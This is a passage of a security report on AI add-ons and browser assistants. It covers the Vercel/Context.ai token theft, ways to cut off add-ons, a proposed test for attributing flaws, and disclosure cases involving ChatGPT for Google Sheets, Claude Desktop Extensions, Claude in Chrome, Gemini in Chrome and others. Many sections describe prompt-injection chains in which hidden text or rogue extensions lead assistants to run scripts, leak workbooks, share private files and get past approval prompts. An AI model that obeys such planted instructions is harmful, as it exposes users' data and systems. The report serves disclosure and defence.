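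Trend Micro traces the theft to about February 2026, when malware that steals saved credentials infected a Context.ai employee's computer, reportedly after the employee downloaded cheat scripts for a video game. In March, the intruder used the stolen credentials to enter Context.ai's cloud systems and take users' tokens. The intruder used one of these tokens to get into the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account.

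Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder went from the Workspace account into the employee's Vercel account, then into Vercel's internal systems, and read customers' environment variables. These are settings an application needs to run, and they often include passwords and keys. Customers therefore lost credentials because of one click by a Vercel employee, even if they had never heard of Context.ai. Vercel let customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading it back, but Trend Micro reports that the option was off by default. SecurityBrief UK's *Vercel breach linked to compromised Context.ai integration* (2026) repeats Vercel's statement that it had no evidence of access to variables marked sensitive.

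Context.ai had noticed the intruder in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one customer, and closed the cloud environment and the consumer product. But it did not realise until 19 April, when Vercel gave it new information, that the intruder had probably taken tokens. Closing the product did not cancel those tokens, because Google had issued them and controlled whether they still worked.

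Context.ai could have cancelled every token in March without knowing which ones the intruder held. Salesloft had done this for Drift by replacing the central keys that its tokens depended on. Cancelling the tokens would have caused little disruption, because Context.ai was closing the product anyway and its users no longer needed the connection. In its statement of 19 April, Context.ai does not mention revoking tokens at either point.

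Vercel published its bulletin on 19 April, along with the identifier of Context.ai's app so that other Google Workspace administrators could look for it. Vercel warned that the theft might affect hundreds of Context.ai's users across many organisations. Borecraft (2026), citing the security researcher Jaime Blasco, reported by 23 April that Context.ai's Chrome extension was gone and that Google had deleted the account behind the app. This report is second-hand, and neither Vercel nor Context.ai says when the stolen token stopped working.

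One Vercel customer said publicly that OpenAI had notified him on 10 April that an API key he had stored only in Vercel had leaked. Trend Micro treats this as a single unconfirmed report, and it does not show that Vercel knew of the theft then. If the report is accurate, OpenAI, a model vendor with no part in the add-on, saw a consequence of the theft nine days before Vercel's customers heard about it.

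Vercel's customers then had to replace their own keys. Vercel told them that deleting their projects, or even their accounts, would not be enough, because a stolen key would still give access to the database or payment service that issued it. Vercel later found a few more compromised accounts and closed the incident on 16 October, six months after the first bulletin.

Context.ai's statement emphasizes Vercel's permissive settings, while Vercel's bulletin starts with the break-in at Context.ai. Both points are fair. Context.ai was responsible for guarding the tokens and cancelling them after the intrusion. Vercel could have required an administrator to approve broad access, which would have stopped the attack chain regardless of what happened at Context.ai. Blaming the employee is least useful, because a company that lets all staff approve access to its systems should expect someone to click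 "Allow All".

### Choosing how to cut an add-on off

These cases involve several kinds of shutdown, and none of them stops everything. The table compares the four main ones.

| Means | Who holds it | How fast it works | What it leaves running | Cost of a mistaken shutdown |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Revoking tokens | The account provider, for all customers; the developer, for its own app; users and administrators, for their own accounts | Often within minutes, though some services accept a short-lived token until it expires | The add-on itself, API keys and tokens from other providers; users may be able to reconnect | Users have to approve the add-on again, and records of old grants may disappear |
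| Removing the add-on from the store | The host platform | At once for new installations | Installed copies and the tokens they use | The developer loses new customers, but existing users notice little |
| Disabling it remotely | The host platform; the developer, if the add-on depends on its server | At once on a server; on users' devices, when the software next checks for instructions | Tokens and keys that an intruder has already copied for use elsewhere | Every customer loses the function together and cannot restore it |
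| Blocking it as an administrator | The customer | Often within minutes, once the administrator knows of the problem | The add-on at other organisations, on personal accounts and sometimes in earlier installations | One organisation loses the function and can reverse its own decision |

The right way to cut off an add-on depends on the cause. If an intruder has stolen tokens, revoking them is urgent, and disabling the add-on on users' computers does little because the intruder is not using those computers. A malicious extension that copies chats from the screen needs no token, so the host has to disable the installed copies as well as remove the listing.

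An honest add-on misled by hidden text poses a different problem. Revoking an OAuth token would not have stopped the Claude for Excel leak, because the figures left through a formula. Anthropic could have turned off the whole add-in, or only stopped it from writing formulas that contact outside addresses, so users could still ask questions about their workbooks. Developers who build partial switches like this in advance can act on weaker evidence, because a mistaken shutoff disrupts their users less.

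A model vendor whose model powers another developer's add-on can also refuse that developer's requests. The assistant then stops answering, but the developer's tokens remain valid and its software can still read the user's files. The vendor would have to warn the host platform or the customers to get that access revoked.

The Drift case suggests an order for responding to stolen tokens. The account provider first saves the list of who granted what, then revokes the tokens and blocks new approvals at the same time. The developer alerts every other host whose tokens it stored, without waiting for signs of misuse there. Customers revoke the keys that no one else can revoke and replace any passwords in the stolen data. They reconnect last, after someone has found and closed the intruder's way in. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect at the start, which was convenient but risky.

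Acting early also means shutting down some products that were safe. When Salesforce disabled all Salesloft apps on 28 August 2025, it had no evidence of misuse beyond Drift. Customers of Salesloft's main product could not import records from Salesforce or keep the two systems in sync, and its deal and forecasting pages stopped working or showed old figures. Salesforce restored the connection on 7 September, after Mandiant confirmed that the product was separate from Drift. In hindsight, the ten-day interruption was unnecessary for the main product. But the shutdown was reasonable on 28 August, when Salesforce knew only that an intruder had been inside a company that held tokens for both products and that Salesloft's first estimate of the damage had been too low.

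Larger developers can pay for an investigation that gets their add-ons reconnected, but small developers may not be able to, so a precautionary shutdown could become permanent for them. Host platforms should therefore say at the start what evidence would end a shutdown, and accept a cheaper check if the add-on had little access.

A host that disables an add-on should give its reasons, because it may compete with that add-on. Microsoft sells Copilot in Excel, where Anthropic offers Claude, and Google's Gemini competes with ChatGPT in Google Sheets. Neither company appears in these cases to have shut down a rival without cause. But a host that loses little from a mistaken shutdown, and might gain customers from it, needs to show what it saw and when it acted. An administrator has no such conflict and can block an add-on sooner if the organisation already knows which add-ons its staff have connected.

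## Receiving a report and deciding whose flaw it is

Outside researchers found many of the flaws in AI add-ons described so far. A researcher usually reports a flaw to the company whose name is on the side panel, and that company has to decide whether the flaw is real and whether it can fix the flaw alone. If the company checks only its own part of the system, it may wrongly close the report, and another company that could have stopped the attack may never hear about the flaw.

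### A test for attributing a flaw

The procedure below is a proposal based on these cases, and no standards body has adopted it.

The company that receives a report accepts it, whichever channel it came through and whoever seems to be at fault. A named employee then takes charge of it and replies to the researcher.

Engineers then reproduce the attack. They need to use the same file, user request, model, add-on version and settings as the researcher, because a small change in any of them can alter the result. They also need to run the attack many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same request and one failed attempt shows little. Microsoft's GitHub at first dismissed a report about its Copilot agent as a known issue that it "could not reproduce". It later paid the researcher $500, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties,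 then kept quiet*.

Once the attack works reliably, the engineers change one part at a time and restore it before changing the next. With a spreadsheet assistant, they might switch to another model, disable the host function that sends data out, or turn off the connector that brought in the hidden text. After each change, they repeat the attack and check that the assistant can still do what the user asked, because even uninstalling the add-on would stop the attack.

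Suppose an attack succeeds in 18 of 20 runs. With a newer model it succeeds in three of 20, and with the host function disabled it never succeeds. The newer model reduces the risk, and disabling the function appears to stop the attack. But 20 failures in a row are weak evidence on their own, since an attack that works 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row. If the host's change is to ordinary software, engineers can also read the code to confirm that it blocks the attack.

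The last step is to list every party that could have stopped the attack by making a change on its own, and to send each of them the report. For the Claude for Excel leak, the list would have included both Anthropic and Microsoft.

The test can miss something when an attacker has two ways to get data out, because blocking either one leaves the other open. No single change seems to work, so the engineers have to try changes in pairs. The test also identifies who could repair a flaw, not who should. A customer could nearly always have prevented an attack by keeping outside data away from the assistant, but that would make the assistant much less useful. When several parties could act, it makes sense to start with the one that can protect every customer with the least disruption to legitimate use.

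### ChatGPT for Google Sheets

OpenAI's add-on for Google Sheets had more than 185,000 downloads within a month of its launch in 2026. PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes an attack on a user who imports outside data into a company's financial model and asks ChatGPT to help combine the two. Instructions hidden in white text led ChatGPT to run a script that the attacker controlled.

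The script sent the financial model to the attacker's server. It found a link to a budget spreadsheet in the stolen data, copied that workbook too, and continued until it had taken 12 workbooks. It could do this because it ran with the permissions the user had granted to the add-on, which covered other workbooks in the account. The same kind of script could edit workbooks, display a fake login window, or cover the whole sidebar with an imitation of ChatGPT that recorded everything the user typed. Pressing the "stop" button did not halt a script that was already running.

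The attack worked even when the user had turned off the add-on's "Apply edits automatically" setting and so expected to approve ChatGPT's changes. The add-on probably required approval before ChatGPT edited cells but not before it ran a script, even though a script could also edit cells. According to PromptArmor's guide to spreadsheet assistants, the user approved ordinary edits only once per session, and that approval covered later edits.

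PromptArmor emailed OpenAI on 8 May 2026. It received an automated reply about the reporting channel and confirmed the same day that it preferred email. It wrote again on 12 and 18 May, heard nothing and published its findings on 27 May. A member of OpenAI's security team then wrote on the forum Hacker News that the report had "slipped through a crack in our disclosure pipeline". By then, OpenAI had removed the model's ability to write Apps Script, Google's language for automating Sheets and its other office products. The employee said this should eliminate the risk to the add-on's users, and that OpenAI would reconsider how it isolates such code and review similar functions elsewhere.

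OpenAI could evidently act quickly once the right people had read the report. It lost the 19 days before publication at the receiving step, before anyone had to decide whose flaw it was. The exchange about channels suggests that OpenAI may handle emailed reports differently from those sent through its bounty platform, but the company did not explain in its statement what went wrong.

One forum commenter objected that the attack had manipulated the user, not the model, because the test request told ChatGPT to follow the workflow in the imported sheet. This is a fair criticism of the experiment. The attack might have succeeded less often with a neutral question, so a good reproduction would try both wordings. But a user who asks an assistant to follow a sheet's steps for updating a financial model has not agreed to send 12 workbooks to a stranger.

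Under the attribution test, OpenAI clearly belongs on the list, because removing one tool closed the attack route. A more resistant model would only have made the attack less likely to succeed. Narrower permissions would have protected the other 11 workbooks but not the open one.

Google probably belongs on the list too. It runs Apps Script and could in principle require the user's approval before an add-on's script sends data to an unfamiliar server. Only Google can test whether this would break too many legitimate add-ons. Google also lists the add-on in its Workspace marketplace, where OpenAI tells users they can bring in context from Gmail, Stripe and SharePoint. A reviewer at Google could have seen from that listing that the add-on would expose the same model to both emails from strangers and private workbooks.

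PromptArmor's timeline records contact only with OpenAI. OpenAI's statement mentions a review of how the feature works with Google's interfaces, but neither company says that it told Google or that Google took any action.

### The dispute over Claude Desktop Extensions

In February 2026, Anthropic rejected a report of a similar problem. This time no outside host could share the responsibility, because Anthropic trains the model, makes the Claude Desktop application and runs the marketplace for its extensions.

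A Claude Desktop Extension is a package that connects Claude to a service or to a program on the user's computer. Unlike Chrome extensions, which run in a sandbox, these extensions run with the user's full privileges, so they can read files, use stored credentials and issue system commands. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test in which researchers gave Claude access to both Google Calendar and a tool that runs commands. They asked Claude to check the latest events and take care of them. One event contained instructions to download and run code, and Claude followed them. An outsider who could put an event in someone's calendar might therefore take over that person's computer. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions.

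LayerX argues that Anthropic should have built a fixed barrier between sources that outsiders can write to and tools that run code. It says there is no legitimate reason for calendar text to reach such a tool unless the user has knowingly agreed at least once. LayerX researcher Roy Paz rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard severity scale from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST).

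Anthropic replied that the attack "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks it designs the product to resist. It called the extensions a local development tool whose users choose what to install and what to permit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A spokesperson added that the victim must have "granted permission to run them without prompts", and advised the same caution as with any third-party software. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* cites LayerX's account for a further reason, that a fix would limit Claude's freedom to combine tools and make it less useful. Anthropic's quoted replies do not include this argument.

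The spokesperson's point about prompts matters because LayerX stresses that no confirmation appeared but does not say whether the researchers had turned confirmations off. If they had, a user who left them on would have had a chance to refuse the command. LayerX's term "zero-click" is also not quite accurate, since the user had to ask Claude to act on the calendar. But counting that request as user interaction would lower the flaw's CVSS version 3 score only to about 9.6, which is still critical.

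Anthropic's reply is less convincing about what the user agreed to. Someone who lets Claude run commands without asking each time presumably expects those commands to serve their own requests. Allowing Claude to read a calendar and run commands does not mean allowing anyone who can write in the calendar to run commands. The comparison with third-party software has the same weakness. A careful user could inspect both extensions and find nothing wrong, because one only reads events and the other only runs what it receives. The problem arises when Claude, which Anthropic controls, connects the two.

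By the attribution test, the customer could have stopped the attack by keeping prompts on or by not installing the command tool. Anthropic could have stopped it for everyone by having the desktop application ask for fresh approval whenever Claude wants to run a command after reading outside content. Ordinary code would enforce this as a fixed rule, so it would apply even if that content had misled the model. The rule would interrupt people who want Claude to work unattended, but they could knowingly turn it off.

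Udo Schneider of Trend Micro gave The Decoder a broader version of this rule, in which an agent should have at most two of four abilities at once: communicating with the outside, accessing sensitive data, processing untrusted content and storing information long term. He has little objection to giving an agent more if people deliberately accept the added risk and keep it under control. Anthropic could reasonably offer the combination on those terms, but permission to use each tool separately does not meet them.

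LayerX reported that the flaw was unfixed when it published its findings. Anthropic later took a similar position on its programming agent, Claude Code. Under Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026, the user is responsible if they turn on automatic edits and other software then runs an altered file.

The year before, Anthropic had been more willing to accept a report from Koi. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*, Koi found that prompt injection could exploit three of Anthropic's own extensions, which connected Claude to Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. Anthropic rated the flaws high severity (8.9). The security site BeyondMachines reports that Anthropic fixed them in version 0.1.9 by making the extensions treat special characters safely before passing text to AppleScript, a language for automating Macs.

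In both cases, text from outside could cause code to run on a user's computer. Koi found faulty code in Anthropic's own extensions, whereas LayerX found a dangerous path between parts that each worked as designed. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but the difference suggests why reports of flaws between parts are harder to get accepted.

### What the reporting programmes accept

Many companies run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The bounty's scope helps show which flaws a company treats as its own, although a company can fix a flaw without paying for the report.

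OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for risks that may not meet its definition of a security vulnerability. The news site DIGIT reports that the programme also covers connectors and integrations built on MCP. Anthropic set out its current rules on 7 May 2026. Google opened a bug bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025 (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Its *Chrome Extensions Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover browser extensions separately. Microsoft widened its bounties in December 2025 to include flaws in other companies' code (*Evolving our approach to coordinated security research*).

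| Company | Prompt injection | Other companies' code |
| - | - | - |
| OpenAI | Accepted if an outsider's text makes an agent leak data or do harm in at least half of attempts; jailbreaks excluded | Connectors and MCP integrations, provided that researchers follow the other company's terms |
| Anthropic | Not named; the programme covers "infrastructure and code" and excludes "model content and responses" | A possible $100 for a flaw that another company repairs with Anthropic coordinating |
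| Google | Accepted when it causes harm such as leaking data or changing an account | The AI programme covers Google's products, and the extension programme covers Google's own extensions |
| Microsoft | No separate test in the December 2025 rule | Any critical flaw with a direct, demonstrable effect on Microsoft's online services |

Google's AI bounty programme seems to exclude cases where someone merely gets a model to produce unwanted text, and to pay when the text leads to unauthorised action. SecurityWeek states that prompt injections are outside the programme, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples of prompt injections that qualify. In one, injected text causes Google Home to unlock a door. In the other, it sends a summary of the victim's email to the attacker. Google's distinction is sensible for an AI add-on because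 it depends on the damage, not on whether the model or the code made the mistake.

Anthropic's rules are less clear. A researcher who hijacks one of its add-ins could describe the result as a flaw in the add-in's code or as a bad response from the model. Anthropic has a separate email address for model problems, so the choice affects which team sees the report first. OpenAI says its safety and security teams may pass reports to each other, so a report sent to the wrong programme may still reach the right team.

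OpenAI's 50% threshold makes reports easier to reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 10% of the time would, on average, succeed against 100 of every 1,000 users targeted. The threshold is reasonable as a condition for payment if OpenAI still investigates serious attacks that fall below it.

Microsoft's expanded bug bounty comes closest to recognising that one company's product can expose another's customers. Tom Gallagher, head of engineering at Microsoft's security response centre, wrote that flaws often emerge "at the seams where components interact". Microsoft promised to do whatever it takes to remedy a qualifying flaw, even in code it does not own. The expansion led to more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in awards, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. Microsoft paid more than $20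 million in total awards that year, so this was a small share, but the researchers might otherwise have had no reason to report to Microsoft.

The wider rule might still not cover a leak like CellShock. The formula ran in Excel on the user's own computer, and it is unclear whether Microsoft would regard that as a direct effect on an online service. Microsoft's *Open Source Bounty Program*, revised in October 2026, also normally excludes flaws that depend on extensions not included with Visual Studio Code, its code editor. An excluded report may still qualify for an award under a different policy.

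Google once went further as a host, paying researchers from October 2017 for flaws they found in other companies' popular Android apps, Android Authority reports. Google (2019) reported paying more than $265,000 in total and announced a second programme for evidence that Android apps, Chrome extensions or software using its OAuth system were misusing people's data. Google has since closed the 2017 programme. A similar programme for AI add-ons would have given PromptArmor a reason to send its Sheets finding to Google as well as OpenAI.

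Confidentiality rules can discourage researchers from reporting a flaw to both the model vendor and the host platform. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even a flaw's existence "to a third party or to the public" until it has confirmed in writing, but says they may report similar flaws to other organisations. A researcher who finds a flaw that spans Claude for Excel and Excel itself could reasonably be unsure which rule applies. Until it closed its separate disclosure programme in May, Anthropic (2026) told researchers to report a flaw affecting several AI services to each company, but it did not mention host platforms.

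Researchers who submit a report already give Anthropic the right to share its details with other companies. Anthropic could therefore forward the report to Microsoft and tell the researcher that it has done so. Anthropic is also more likely than an outside researcher to know whom to contact there.

### Who assigns a CVE

Once several companies know about a flaw, a CVE identifier gives them and their customers a common name for it. CVE Numbering Authorities assign these identifiers, usually for their own products. OpenAI is one of them, and its policy covers flaws that outsiders report in its systems and in software it distributes (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI could therefore assign a CVE to a flaw in its Sheets add-on.

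The CVE Program generally counts two flaws separately if they can be fixed independently. If Google found a flaw of its own in Apps Script, that flaw could get a second CVE. But a company may be able to stop an attack even if its product has no flaw. Microsoft could have blocked the image formula in the Claude for Excel leak, but it could argue that the formula worked as designed and needed no CVE. The attribution test helps identify which companies should discuss whose flaw it is, but they still have to reach a decision.

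When many add-ons use the same model, hidden text that misleads it may be dangerous in an add-on that can run scripts and nearly harmless in one that can only summarise the open page. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot for the same problem in ordinary software, where a flaw in a shared component does not necessarily affect every product that contains it. The pilot explores how suppliers could add information about their own products to an existing CVE record. The same approach would let each add-on developer state whether its product was affected, so the model vendor would not have to assess every add-on.

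Model vendors also find flaws in other companies' software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI discovers through its own use of a product, so it could apply to a weakness in Google Sheets that OpenAI noticed while repairing its add-on. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would give AI companies a formal role as finders, because they may discover flaws faster and in greater numbers than the existing process was designed to handle. The pilot supplements the CVE Program's rules for numbering authorities.

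Companies do not always assign CVEs to prompt injection flaws. The researcher Aonan Guan hijacked three AI agents that work inside GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent. Instructions in a title, comment or similar text led each agent to reveal secret keys. All three companies paid Guan, but The Next Web reports that none assigned a CVE or published an advisory. Anthropic rated the severity of its flaw 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 and updated its documentation. Under its current bounty rules, Anthropic pays $100 for reports that lead only to a warning in the documentation.

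Guan's attacks worked through particular products with particular access to secrets, so a CVE could identify the versions that exposed those secrets without implying that the model itself was fixed. This addresses an objection the companies might raise, that prompt injection is a general weakness of language models and a CVE could wrongly suggest an update had removed it. Security scanners rely on CVE records, so without one they would not warn customers still using an old version.

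### Coordinating several companies

In its guidelines on multi-party disclosure, FIRST advises companies to establish contacts and procedures before they need them, keep one another informed and plan for details leaking early. It also recommends bringing in a neutral coordinator when the companies cannot manage the process well themselves. For an AI add-on, the model vendor, developer and host could exchange security contacts when the add-on enters the marketplace. They could also agree that whoever receives a report stays in charge of it until another company accepts that role in writing.

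*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a shared system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard report form, companies would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a common infrastructure would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect. This suits add-ons because a researcher often cannot tell from outside whether the model, the side panel or the host is easiest to repair.

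Sending a report to more companies also increases the chance that it leaks before a repair is ready. A coordinator could limit that risk by first sending a short description without the working attack, then the full details only to companies that confirm they control a relevant part. In the Sheets case, a coordinator who had heard nothing from OpenAI by 12 May could have tried another contact there and alerted Google. Google could then have suspended the add-on while OpenAI found the missing report.

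## Repairing the flaw

Once a company accepts that it can stop an attack, it has to decide what to change. It can retrain the model, rewrite part of the add-on, remove a function or choose a safer default, and the host platform can change its own software. Some of these repairs only make the attack less likely to succeed, while others block the route it used, however the attacker words the instructions.

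### Where a company can make a repair

The table gives typical speeds, based on the cases in this report. A company can work faster if it has prepared for the change.

| Level | Who can make the repair | How fast | What it achieves |
| - | - | - | - |
| Model training | The model vendor | Often slow, though the vendor can update filters around the model sooner | Lowers the odds of an attack |
| Add-on code | The add-on developer | Days or weeks | Can rule out one route |
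| Removal of a capability | Usually the developer; the host platform, if the capability depends on its interface | Days if users can manage without it, months if they rely on it | Rules out attacks that need the capability |
| Host interface | The host platform | Weeks or months, since the change may affect other add-ons | Can rule out a route for every add-on |
| Default settings | The developer or host platform; administrators, for their own organisation | Days | Lowers the odds, unless an administrator can lock the setting |

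A company can combine several levels. Anthropic changed both the approval dialog and the default model in Claude for Excel, for example.

Removing a capability is the simplest repair to understand. OpenAI did this when it took script writing out of ChatGPT for Google Sheets. Removal can be much slower when the capability is itself a product. Claude Dispatch, for example, lets people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on their computer. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that a browser extension able to control the claude.ai website could send commands through Dispatch, even to a different computer signed in to the same account.

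Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, reported the flaw to Anthropic on 14 May 2026. Anthropic accepted the report and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October, 170 days later. The flaw remained unfixed in the meantime, and on 4 November Weizman still described the retirement as under way. According to Weizman, two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, allow the same attack. If so, the user's computer will still be exposed through those features after Dispatch is retired.

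### Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is an extension that reads web pages, clicks and types for the user. Researchers published three flaws in it between March and July 2026, all involving a minor feature for teaching new users. Anthropic's website could send the extension a practice task, which Claude then carried out. The extension could not reliably tell whether a task really came from Anthropic's website or from the user.

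Koi Security reported the earliest of the three, ShadowPrompt, on 26 December 2025, and The Hacker News (2026) covered it in March. The extension, which had more than three million users, accepted tasks from any web address ending in claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted a CAPTCHA (a puzzle used to tell people from bots) made by another company, Arkose Labs. Koi found that an old version of the puzzle was still online and would run an outsider's code. A malicious website could load it invisibly and use it to send Claude instructions without the user clicking anything.

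Either company could break this chain. On 15 January, 20 days after the report, Anthropic released a version of the extension that accepted tasks only from claude.ai itself. Koi repeated the attack three days later and confirmed that it failed. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions were safe only if Arkose repaired the puzzle too. Koi told Arkose on 3 February, and Arkose took the old version offline 16 days later.

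Koi praised Anthropic's speed, and the repair stopped the attack. But Koi's timeline records no contact with Arkose until 39 days after the original report. Arkose confirmed its flaw within a day of hearing about it, so it could probably have protected the older versions in January if someone had told it in December.

Anthropic's new check also left a gap. It verified which website a task came from, but other extensions can run their own scripts on that website. A task from one of those scripts comes from the right address even though Anthropic did not send it.

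On 27 April 2026, LayerX reported this problem, which it named ClaudeBleed. Its researchers built an extension with no special permissions that ran a script on claude.ai and sent Claude any instructions they liked. Claude shared a private Google Drive file with an outsider, sent email and copied source code from a private GitHub project. When Claude asked for confirmation, the script kept sending approval until Claude went ahead. Claude consistently refused to share some company files externally, so the researchers relabelled the page's sharing button as a request for feedback, and Claude clicked it.

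Anthropic answered the next day that it already knew of the flaw. It said it had written a fix that "removes the affected message handler", the part of the extension that received the tasks. Removing the handler would have closed the route. But when version 1.0.70 came out on 6 May, LayerX found the handler still there. Anthropic had instead added approval requests in the extension's side panel, where other extensions cannot click them.

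LayerX got around the new requests in two ways. The requests did not appear if the user had chosen "Act without asking", a mode that lets Claude work unattended. Otherwise, a rogue extension could open a separate Claude session that behaved as though the user had chosen that mode. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, dates the bypass to within a day of the update. Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked about the repair (*Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension*).

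LayerX recommended that Anthropic authenticate each message, accept messages only from extensions it trusts, and tie each approval to a single action so that nobody can reuse it. Single-use approvals would have stopped the script from getting Claude to comply by sending repeated approvals. Authentication would be harder to get right, because if the website holds the secret that proves a message is genuine, a rogue script on the same page may be able to read or use it. Removing the handler, as Anthropic first said it would, avoids that problem but also removes a practice feature.

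### The July finding

Anthropic restricted the feature further in May. Outside scripts could no longer supply their own instructions and were limited to nine fixed tasks. This was an improvement, but three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. Manifold Security, another firm that studies AI agents, found that a script could start a task by imitating a click on the practice button, because the extension never checked whether a person had made the click.

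In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in that mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" turned on. Switching between Claude models made no difference, because the fault was in the extension's code. Manifold proposed a one-line fix that would reject simulated clicks.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed Manifold's report as part of the earlier ClaudeBleed report, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". Anthropic marked the ClaudeBleed report resolved before 9 June. Yet on 7 July, Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80, eight releases after the one it had tested. The Hacker News unpacked the same version and confirmed this. Anthropic had released no patch by 14 July.

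Merging two reports with the same cause is sensible because one repair may resolve both, but it is safe only if engineers test the repair against both attacks before closing either report. Anthropic may have decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, since most users would still see an approval request, but it did not say so publicly.

Manifold also reported that the side panel would start without any approval step if its internal address specified this. Anthropic treated the report as informational, not as a flaw, because only the extension could set that address. That is fair if the code is considered alone, but LayerX had already abused the way the panel started, and another bug of that kind would let an attacker silently read someone's mail by simulating a click. Starting every session in the mode that asks for approval would be an easy precaution.

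Users had only stopgaps in the meantime. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) advised them to turn off "Act without asking", remove extensions they did not trust and consider disabling Claude on computers that handled sensitive mail.

By 4 September, Borah, who works for the AI agent security vendor Akto, had described both ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed as closed, but without naming the version in which Anthropic completed the ClaudeBleed repair. Anthropic has made the extension generally available since the July reports. "Automatically approve" is now the default, so a simulated click that still worked would often be screened by Claude, whereas in July it went to the user for approval. The screening also raises a privacy concern because, according to Anthropic, it can include the latest screenshot, and the company can keep a copy.

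### A flaw only the browser's maker could repair

Anthropic could have repaired ClaudeBleed itself. With the Gemini panel in Google's Chrome, no add-on developer could have helped.

Chrome lets extensions alter web pages, which is how advert blockers work. An extension may therefore alter Gemini's website in an ordinary tab, where the site has no special powers. But Chrome also loads the same website in a built-in side panel, where the site can read files on the computer, take screenshots and use the camera and microphone. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found that an extension could alter the website inside the panel as well. The extension then gained all those powers as soon as the user opened Gemini.

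The repair had to be made in Chrome, because Chrome decides which pages an extension may alter. Retraining the model would not have helped, since the flaw was not in the model. Unit 42 told Google about the flaw on 23 October 2025, and Google released a fix in early January 2026, about ten weeks later. The flaw's identifier is CVE-2026-0628, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave it a severity score of 8.8. A single browser update blocked this attack by every extension, including those that nobody had yet identified as malicious.

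Anthropic cannot stop Chrome from letting other extensions run scripts on claude.ai. It can only make its own extension, Claude in Chrome, trust messages from that site less. Google could help by letting developers identify which script sent a message, or block other extensions from certain pages. Either change might break legitimate extensions, so Google would have to test it widely first.

### Two tests of five assistants

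In August and September 2026, two security firms each showed that they could take over five AI browsers or browser assistants. The firms used different kinds of attack, and the affected companies' responses differed accordingly.

Zenity presented its attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August. It used ordinary content, such as emails, calendar invitations and links, to hijack Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's browser, Comet. In the Claude test, the user asked Claude to summarize an inbox containing one malicious email. According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, the attack copied the victim's Gmail, shared their whole Google Drive and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. It worked even when the user had set Claude to ask before acting. The attack relied on a tool that lets Claude run code on any open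 page, so Anthropic could limit it by restricting the tool as well as by training the model.

A repair in ordinary code can still fail, as Perplexity's did. Zenity had used a calendar invitation to make the Comet browser read files on the victim's computer, and Perplexity responded by blocking the agent from opening file addresses. Zenity got past the block twice by writing the addresses in slightly different forms. A fixed rule stops an attack only if it covers every way of making the same request. Blocking the browser's underlying ability to read files for the agent would have been safer than searching addresses for a forbidden pattern.

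Zenity told all five companies before its talk. Some issued patches, while others declined and described the behaviour as intended, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. Michael Bargury, Zenity's technology chief, said, "This is not a bug we can patch away", because an agent that carries information between websites undoes the separation browsers normally keep between them. Zenity sells security for AI agents, but academic researchers met similar resistance. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity and OpenAI declined a report from the university's study of AI browsers, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with the researchers.

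Forever Security's September test, BragJack, used a rogue extension and no misleading documents. Weizman extended the method behind the Chrome flaw to Comet, Edge, Claude in Chrome and Opera Neon, Opera's AI browser. In each product, the assistant accepted commands from one trusted web page, which the extension took over. The effects varied with the powers each company had given its assistant. The extension could direct the agent in all four products, but it could read local files only in Comet, where it could also take screenshots. All five companies paid a bounty, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026).

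| Product | Response to Zenity's attacks, or result | Response to Forever Security's attack |
| - | - | - |
| Gemini in Chrome | Zenity bypassed Google's block on pages served from the user's own computer | Fixed in January 2026, with a CVE; $7,000 |
| Copilot in Edge | Zenity bypassed a similar block by Microsoft | Fixed on 2 July 2026, with a CVE; $5,000 |
| Comet | Perplexity blocked file access, and Zenity bypassed the block twice | No CVE; $7,000 |
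| Claude in Chrome | Zenity reported the attack to Anthropic and describes no repair | No CVE; $600 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Zenity reported the attacks to OpenAI and describes no repair; OpenAI had planned to close Atlas on 9 August | Not tested |
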